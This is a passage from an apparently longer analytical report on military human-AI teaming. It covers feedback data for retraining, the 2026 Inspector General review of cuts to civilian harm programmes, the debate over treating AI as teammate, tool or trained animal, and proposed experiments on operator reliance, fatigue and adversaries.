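Some makers of self-driving cars save data mainly when the driver and the AI disagree, according to the National Academies. At the air base, this practice would capture the 30 rejected detections but none of the 70 errors on which operator and software agreed. To find those errors, someone would have to check a random sample of accepted labels against other evidence, without seeing what the software or the operator had decided. The engineers would also need independently confirmed labels to test each new version.

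### What to record, and why the truth is scarce

Tests before fielding measure how often operators follow correct and incorrect labels. A unit can keep measuring this after fielding if it records the same few things for every case.

| What to record | Example from the air base | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | "Hostile", with the score and software version | Separates a change in the model from a change in the crew |
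| Decision | Rejected after a look at the flight schedule | Measures reliance |
| Time taken | 22 seconds | Gives warning when checks become too short |
| Later truth | A friendly survey drone, confirmed by its owner | Lets the unit calculate error rates |
| Near miss | A sergeant stopped the jamming at the last moment | Exposes errors before they do harm |

Near misses are valuable because they should be more common than accidents, but crews will hide them if reporting them is likely to lead to punishment.

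Getting the data back to the engineers is also difficult. The National Academies noted that many commercial tools for monitoring and retraining models assume a constant, fast connection, which forward units often lack. A written log takes little bandwidth, but engineers also need the radar and camera recordings, which take more. The committee expected trained people to do some of the monitoring and retraining in the field. It knew of no commercial product that met the Air Force's needs, and in 2023 the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for sustaining AI.

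The hardest information to obtain is whether a judgment turned out to be correct. A hospital laboratory can examine a polyp after the doctor removes it, but a jammed drone may come down behind enemy lines, and an air strike can destroy the evidence of who was in a building. Witnesses may be out of reach or have reasons to lie, and hardly anyone investigates a target that an analyst rejected.

Official findings can be late and incomplete. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports a Pentagon count of civilian deaths for 2025 that excludes strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Even a complete count would help engineers correct a model only if they could match each death to a decision and to what the software had displayed.

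### The inspector general's review of May 2026

An armed force can learn that it misidentified a target by investigating civilian harm. In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026) reported on the Pentagon's 2022 plan to prevent and respond to such harm. The report describes the loss of feedback that any targeting system would need, though it is not about AI.

The plan's 11 objectives included standard reporting of incidents, a shared data platform, a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and measures against target misidentification and cognitive bias. The department had made progress on all of them by February 2025, when senior officials proposed eliminating or sharply reducing parts of the programme. Defense Secretary Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but much of the work had already stopped. The Army had ended funding for the data platform, which was due on 1 October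 2025, and many of the specialist staff had left or moved to other jobs. As of September 2025, the steering committee had not met since December 2024.

The centre shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, and the equivalent team at Central Command shrank from ten to one, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which relays reporting by The Intercept. When Airwars tried to submit evidence of casualties to Southern Command, the command replied that it lacked the infrastructure to handle such reports.

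The system already had problems before the cuts. User testing had found the unfinished platform unusable, and the DoD Inspector General also blamed slow hiring and weak oversight by the steering committee. But with the cuts, the department lost its planned way to collect incidents and lessons in a standard form. The Army also stopped funding instructors for its "red team" course, which trained people to challenge plans and target identifications. Joint Staff and command officials told the inspector general that, in their professional judgement, the cuts increased the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes, but this effect was not measured.

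Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied that the centre still had full-time staff and that the department did not need a new plan to comply with the law. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that some of the disruption came from restructuring, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026).

Meanwhile, the centre had developed an AI assistant to help staff analyse the civilian environment. According to The Intercept (2026), it cut the time needed to produce an assessment by 97% in an Army exercise. To find out whether the faster assessments are accurate, the Army would have to compare them with what its units later learn about the places they strike.

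By August 2026 the department was considering partly restoring the civilian protection programme it had cut, according to *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026). When Hegseth polled top commanders about the programme in 2025, all of them advised him to keep it intact.

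## What should research on human-machine teams cover?

Experiments could answer many of the open questions about operators, but researchers disagree about what to study, starting with how to define the machine's relationship to its operator. Some call the machine a teammate, others call it a tool, and a 2026 proposal compares it to a trained dog.

### Teammate, tool or trained animal?

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the dispute to two computing pioneers in the 1960s, J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart. Licklider imagined computers as partners, while Engelbart wanted them to extend a person's abilities within a system that the person controlled.

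In *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2022 report, the committee chose the team model, with interdependence as its criterion. A soldier may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but the committee did not count these as team members because they have no interdependent capabilities and no shared understanding of the task. An AI system could qualify if it worked with some autonomy and if it and the operator depended on each other's work.

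The committee expected the team model to improve research and design. Studies of military crews in training had found that members of the best crews communicated clearly, helped each other and took on extra tasks when needed. Designers could aim for the same qualities in crews that include software. The committee also argued that coordination matters more as machines become more capable. It saw no reason why every member of a military team must be human, since armed forces have long worked with birds and other animals, and it denied that teammates must have equal authority. It conceded that current AI fell well short of being an effective teammate.

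Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects to the word "teammate" because it implies something designers cannot deliver. He prefers "supertools" or "tele-bots", which make clear that the machine serves a person's goals. In *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his book, he writes that computers are not legally or morally responsible participants. They also don't share a crew's goals. Counter-drone software reduces an error that its developers defined and doesn't care what happens to the air base. A crew that thinks of the software as a fellow defender may expect it to warn them about a threat that nobody trained it to detect.

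Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan warns that people who treat robots as teammates may misuse them out of attachment, expect them to take responsibility, or misjudge what they are for, according to Strategic Finance's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers*. The two sides of the teammate debate differ less than their terms suggest, since both want a human in charge. Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, call the debate "quite sterile" and propose "sidekick" instead. But the label could still change how people behave. *What's in a Name?* (2026) examines how calling an AI a teammate, a support or a tool affects people's acceptance of it, which is different from whether they rely on it soundly.

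In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes that people who work with opaque military AI should be its "handlers", like the handlers of combat dogs. A dog handler cannot see why the dog does what it does, but learns from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. Wood thinks the same familiarity can support trust in an AI system that nobody can fully explain. Handlers would therefore join the project while developers are still training the model. They would learn what data it used, watch it make mistakes and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would judge whether using it was lawful, stop a strike if necessary, and take responsibility for the result. Afterwards, they would help technicians find faults and have a say in retraining.

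Wood also describes where the comparison with dogs fails. A network can spread one fault to many weapons at once, which cannot happen with dogs. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, while an AI system may fail because of poisoned data or electronic attack, so a handler must watch for different signs. Attachment to the machine is also a danger, and Wood cites a news report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. He suggests pairing the handler with the program instead of the vehicle, so that the vehicle remains expendable.

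Nobody has tested the proposal, and its weakest assumption is that familiarity leads to good judgement. Wood concedes in a footnote that pet owners sometimes predict their animals' behaviour less well than their trust would suggest, though they can tell when something is wrong. Familiarity with a reliable machine can also make people complacent, as it has with pilots. Developers might also replace a model every three months, much faster than a dog's temperament changes. Making the handler responsible is fair only if the handler has the time and authority to refuse.

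The three views lead to different measurements, and a study could produce evidence against each of them.

| View | What to measure | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Teammate | Whether person and software cover each other's gaps when the task changes | Crews adapt no better with software built to coordinate than with a plain display |
| Tool | Whether operators can predict, direct and stop the software in time | Operators with full control still follow most wrong labels |
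| Trained animal | Whether people who helped train the software foresee its errors | They foresee no more errors than people who read a good briefing |

The third comparison would be simple to run. Researchers could randomly assign 60 operators to spend two weeks either with the developers of the counter-drone software or on briefings and practice. Both groups would then predict which of 100 new tracks the software would mislabel. A second test after an update would show whether the handlers kept any advantage. If it disappeared, an armed force would have to send its handlers back to the developers for every new version.

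### How the published agendas chose

The 2022 report grew out of a request to advise the Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing on its research agenda. The National Academies formed a committee, which held a two-day workshop in July 2021. The report lists 57 research objectives on subjects including trust, training, information attacks and teams spread across several levels of command. The committee sorted them into work for the next 1–5, 6–10 and 11–15 years, putting the most accessible and fundamental needs first. It did not fully rank them because it considered all of them important. Ranking them by effect would also have been difficult, since the committee knew of no work that had measured how much each feature of a team matters.

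*Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming for the U.S. Navy* (Wong, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop of 23 human-factors scientists, computer scientists and active-duty sailors that reduced the 57 objectives to five priorities, based on the Navy's needs and the feasibility of the research. Shared testbeds and measures of team effectiveness came first, followed by the sharing of tasks between people and AI. The long-term priorities were AI that is aware of its human teammates and development teams that combine several disciplines. None of the five explicitly covers fatigue, long-term use or enemy deception. Only three sailors took part, so the list mostly reflects what researchers thought the fleet needed.

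Participants commonly complained that the field has too many surveys of college students and too few studies of how experts behave. Corey Fallon, one of the paper's authors, described a more practical study. A small group looked through selected training images, including some that the model had misclassified, and could then correctly predict how the model would perform. If larger studies confirm this, operators might not need to spend months with the developers to learn some of what Wood wants handlers to know.

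Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) reviewed existing research and the Pentagon's budget documents in *Trusted Partners*, a CSET report. The word "trust" appeared in 18 of 789 research items on autonomy (about 2%) and 11 of 287 on AI (about 4%). The researchers acknowledge that this count understates the work on related subjects such as reliability. They proposed seven directions for research: operational conditions, differences between allies, transparency, the relation between explanations and reliability, workload, uncertainty, and minimum standards of reliability. None concerns an enemy who studies the operators. Like the 2020 WestExec report, theirs starts from trust, which is a poor guide to what operators do.

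It would also be useful to study whether allies respond differently to AI. In one survey of 18,000 adults, 70% of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25% in the United States. Yet in an earlier study of attitudes to robots, Americans were the most positive. An exercise that gave two allied staffs the same correct and incorrect recommendations could show whether their behaviour differs as well as their attitudes.

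RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), written for Army Futures Command, starts with how soldiers form a unit. In the best small units, soldiers can recognise each other in the dark by silhouette and gait, and the best staffs learn their commander's style over time. The report examines difficulties in pairing soldiers with AI for specific warfighting tasks and recommends ways to overcome them. This focus suits an army that has to make particular systems work, but it leaves out problems specific to ships and air operations centres. A list of obstacles also does not show which one causes the most errors.

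All four agendas treat the person and the machine together, and the first three call for testbeds or research in more realistic conditions. Their agreement is not independent, because the Navy workshop started from the National Academies' list and Erin Chiou, a co-author of the Navy paper, had advised the CSET researchers. An agenda would have a stronger claim to funding if it started from the most harmful errors and proposed a study that could reduce each one. The study designs below use invented numbers to show what would be feasible.

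### Missed targets, experience and whole staffs

Studies of omission errors need to compare people who use the software with people who don't. In an experiment that Konaev and colleagues describe, 25 pilots in a flight simulator missed 55% of the failures that the automation did not report, and all of them shut down an engine after a false fire alarm. To measure how many misses are due to the software, researchers could give two groups of analysts the same airfield images and show only one group the software's boxes around aircraft, with ten aircraft left unmarked. If the unaided analysts found 70% of those ten and the aided analysts found 50%, about 26 analysts in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference, assuming a correlation of 0.2 between one analyst's responses. A third group could use the boxes but have to search the unmarked areas first.

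Experience could help an operator recognise an error or make checking seem unnecessary. In the experiment with pilots, those with more experience were less likely to detect automation failures, but the sample was small. A study could recruit junior enlisted operators, senior sergeants, junior officers and senior officers from similar units, then randomly assign people within each group to work with or without the software. It should record years in the job separately from years with automation. Researchers cannot assign rank at random, but they can vary its influence by telling each operator, for half of the wrong labels, that a superior has already accepted the label. If operators followed those labels more often than the other wrong ones, units would have reason to hide superiors' verdicts until everyone had judged the labels.

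A staff can also make errors that tests of individuals would not reveal. The National Academies committee noted that a team's performance is more than the sum of its members' performances. *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (2024) calls for research on roles, team configurations and trust. A feasible experiment would track errors through a headquarters. For example, the software might overstate a bridge's weight limit. An intelligence officer would copy the figure into a briefing, a planner would route tanks over the bridge, and the commander would see only the route. Researchers would plant ten such errors and count how many reached the final order.

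Twelve staffs could each do two similar exercises, one in which claims from software are labeled as such in every document and one in which the label disappears after the first copy. Half the staffs would start with each version, because people who have found planted errors once will look for them again. With eight people in each staff, the experiment would have 96 participants but only 12 independent groups, so it could detect only a large effect.

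### Fatigue, long use and many machines

Automation can increase the load on the people who remain. Konaev and colleagues cite a RAND estimate that a partly unmanned Army convoy would put 37% fewer soldiers at risk. But each soldier still in the convoy would do more of the sensing and deciding. To test the effect of fatigue, researchers could have 24 counter-drone operators each do two simulator sessions at seven in the morning, one after a normal night's sleep and one at the end of a real night shift. They would randomise the order and use different drones of similar difficulty in the two sessions. Each session would include a calm period and one with radio calls, simultaneous attacks and a senior officer watching. This would show how tiredness and pressure combine, though it could not reproduce the fear of being killed.

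Studies of long-term use are harder to find. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review, criticises research for focusing on isolated phases of a team's development. Early experience can have lasting effects. Jason Wong, the Navy paper's first author, described a poorly tested prototype that its users distrusted immediately. Their trust had not recovered after two weeks and several software patches.

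*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) models how a planner and an AI system might adapt to each other. The model tracks human expertise, the AI's competence, shared awareness, trust, delegated authority and mental load. In a simulated hour of strike planning, both sides improved for about 30 minutes. Uncertainty then caused trust to collapse, and authority returned to the human. The simulation had no human participants, and Maathuis and Cools chose the starting values. The results can help researchers decide what to record over a longer period, but they don't show how real crews would behave.

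An armed force could study real crews at little extra cost while it fields a system. If it can equip only two of 12 air bases every two months, it could choose the order at random. Every month, operators at all 12 bases would identify the same 30 recorded drones, and those who already had the software would use it for half of the recordings. Researchers could compare these operators with those at bases still waiting, to tell whether a decline in unaided skill followed the software's arrival or affected everyone. A year of monthly tests might also show how long crews take to adjust to an update. Because staff would leave during the year, the analysis would have to follow individuals as well as bases.

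*The Right Way to Get to Human-Machine Integration* (Dooley and Miles, 2025) reports that the Army hopes one soldier will control many robots. If each robot needs 20 seconds of attention every four minutes, 12 robots would fill all of the soldier's time. But even with six robots whose needs arise independently, there is a 35% chance that when the soldier turns to one, at least one other also needs help. With ten robots, the chance is 54%.

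An experiment could have the same operators supervise two, four and eight simulated vehicles in random order. While one vehicle requests help, another would drive towards the wrong place without raising an alert. The main measure would be how many operators noticed in time to stop it. In half the runs, several vehicles should have the same fault at once, since shared software makes this possible. An operator who compares vehicles with each other would easily notice a fault in one of them, but might mistake a fault in several for normal behaviour.

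### Language models and enemies who watch

A language model can cause an omission error by leaving something out of a summary. An officer who reads that a village has a clinic, a market and two access roads cannot tell from the summary that the full report also mentions a school. To study this, sixty staff officers could each make ten decisions from sets of documents under the same time limit, five with a model's summary and five without. In some summaries, researchers would leave out one fact that should change the decision. They would compare how often officers took the fact into account with and without a summary, and record which documents the officers opened. Half of the summaries could also list the sections they did not cover, to test whether such a list helps.

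Research on operators would need to include an active opponent, because an enemy could exploit operators' habits without attacking the model. Someone who notices that the air base's crew skips the camera check when three drones arrive together could send two harmless drones with an armed one. After repeated false alarms, the crew could also learn to ignore a certain kind of track. The National Academies' report lists information attacks among the challenges, and Konaev and colleagues describe ways to fool a model, such as altering an image of a turtle so that software classifies it as a gun.

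Two groups of officers could play the attacker in a simulator, with the same drones and the same knowledge of the software. Only one group would see a log of the defending crew's past decisions. If that group succeeded in 12 of 20 runs and the other in 5 of 20, the difference would be a rough estimate, given so few runs, of how much the crew's habits had helped the attackers. The study should then repeat the attacks after the crew has changed its procedure, because a new routine can be as predictable as the old one.

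### What stands in the way

Much of the best data is secret, but researchers can get closer to it by working inside an armed force. *Addressing Challenges of Human AI Teaming Experiments using Naval AI Systems* (2025), from the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a US research network, describes a plan to do this with two Navy systems. Because the Navy writes the code for both systems, researchers could record screens, keystrokes, mouse movements and conversations, and perhaps track operators' eyes. SERC expects the results to be specific to the Navy but the measures of teamwork to be useful elsewhere. A team with security clearance could publish its method before the study, then release the error rates without the images or the system's capabilities. But outsiders could not check the results, and the sponsor could still withhold embarrassing ones. Removing secret details might also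 hide the cause of an error, such as an unusual sensor.

There are few specialist operators, so many studies will be small. Ten units could each test 12 operators on the same recorded cases with the same scoring rules, and researchers could then combine the results for 120 people. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey with co-authors from the Army Research Laboratory, calls for standard testbeds and evaluation methods that would make such pooling easier. But a flaw in a shared test can affect every unit's results. If the test's drones are too easy to identify, for example, all ten units will appear alert. Each unit would need to see its own results as well as the average.

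Laboratory tasks often differ from combat in important ways, yet Chen and colleagues report that an earlier review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems found that most took place in laboratories. Researchers could address this by measuring the same behaviour in a laboratory, a simulator and a field exercise. Armies already hold suitable exercises. The U.S. Army's *Human-Machine Integration* describes an experiment at Project Convergence in March 2024 in which infantry soldiers worked with a robotic dog. If operators followed 20% of wrong labels in the simulator and 35% in the exercise, the simulator results would have been too optimistic. But the exercise would still lack real danger, so researchers could not assume that the rate would rise by another 15 points in combat.

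Finally, developers may replace a model before researchers publish their results. Much stronger models than GPT-4o were available by the time Agarwal and colleagues revised their fact-checking study. Researchers can make their findings last longer by studying types of error instead of products. They could save a model's outputs and replay them with different error rates to test how people respond when errors are rare, clustered or confidently worded. A later team could repeat the experiment with a newer model's outputs. But operators cannot ask a recording follow-up questions, so replay suits image detectors better than conversational assistants. New models may also make mistakes that the old recordings do not contain. In 2023 a National Academies committee endorsed a short test before each major update, and units would still need that test to look for new kinds of mistakes.
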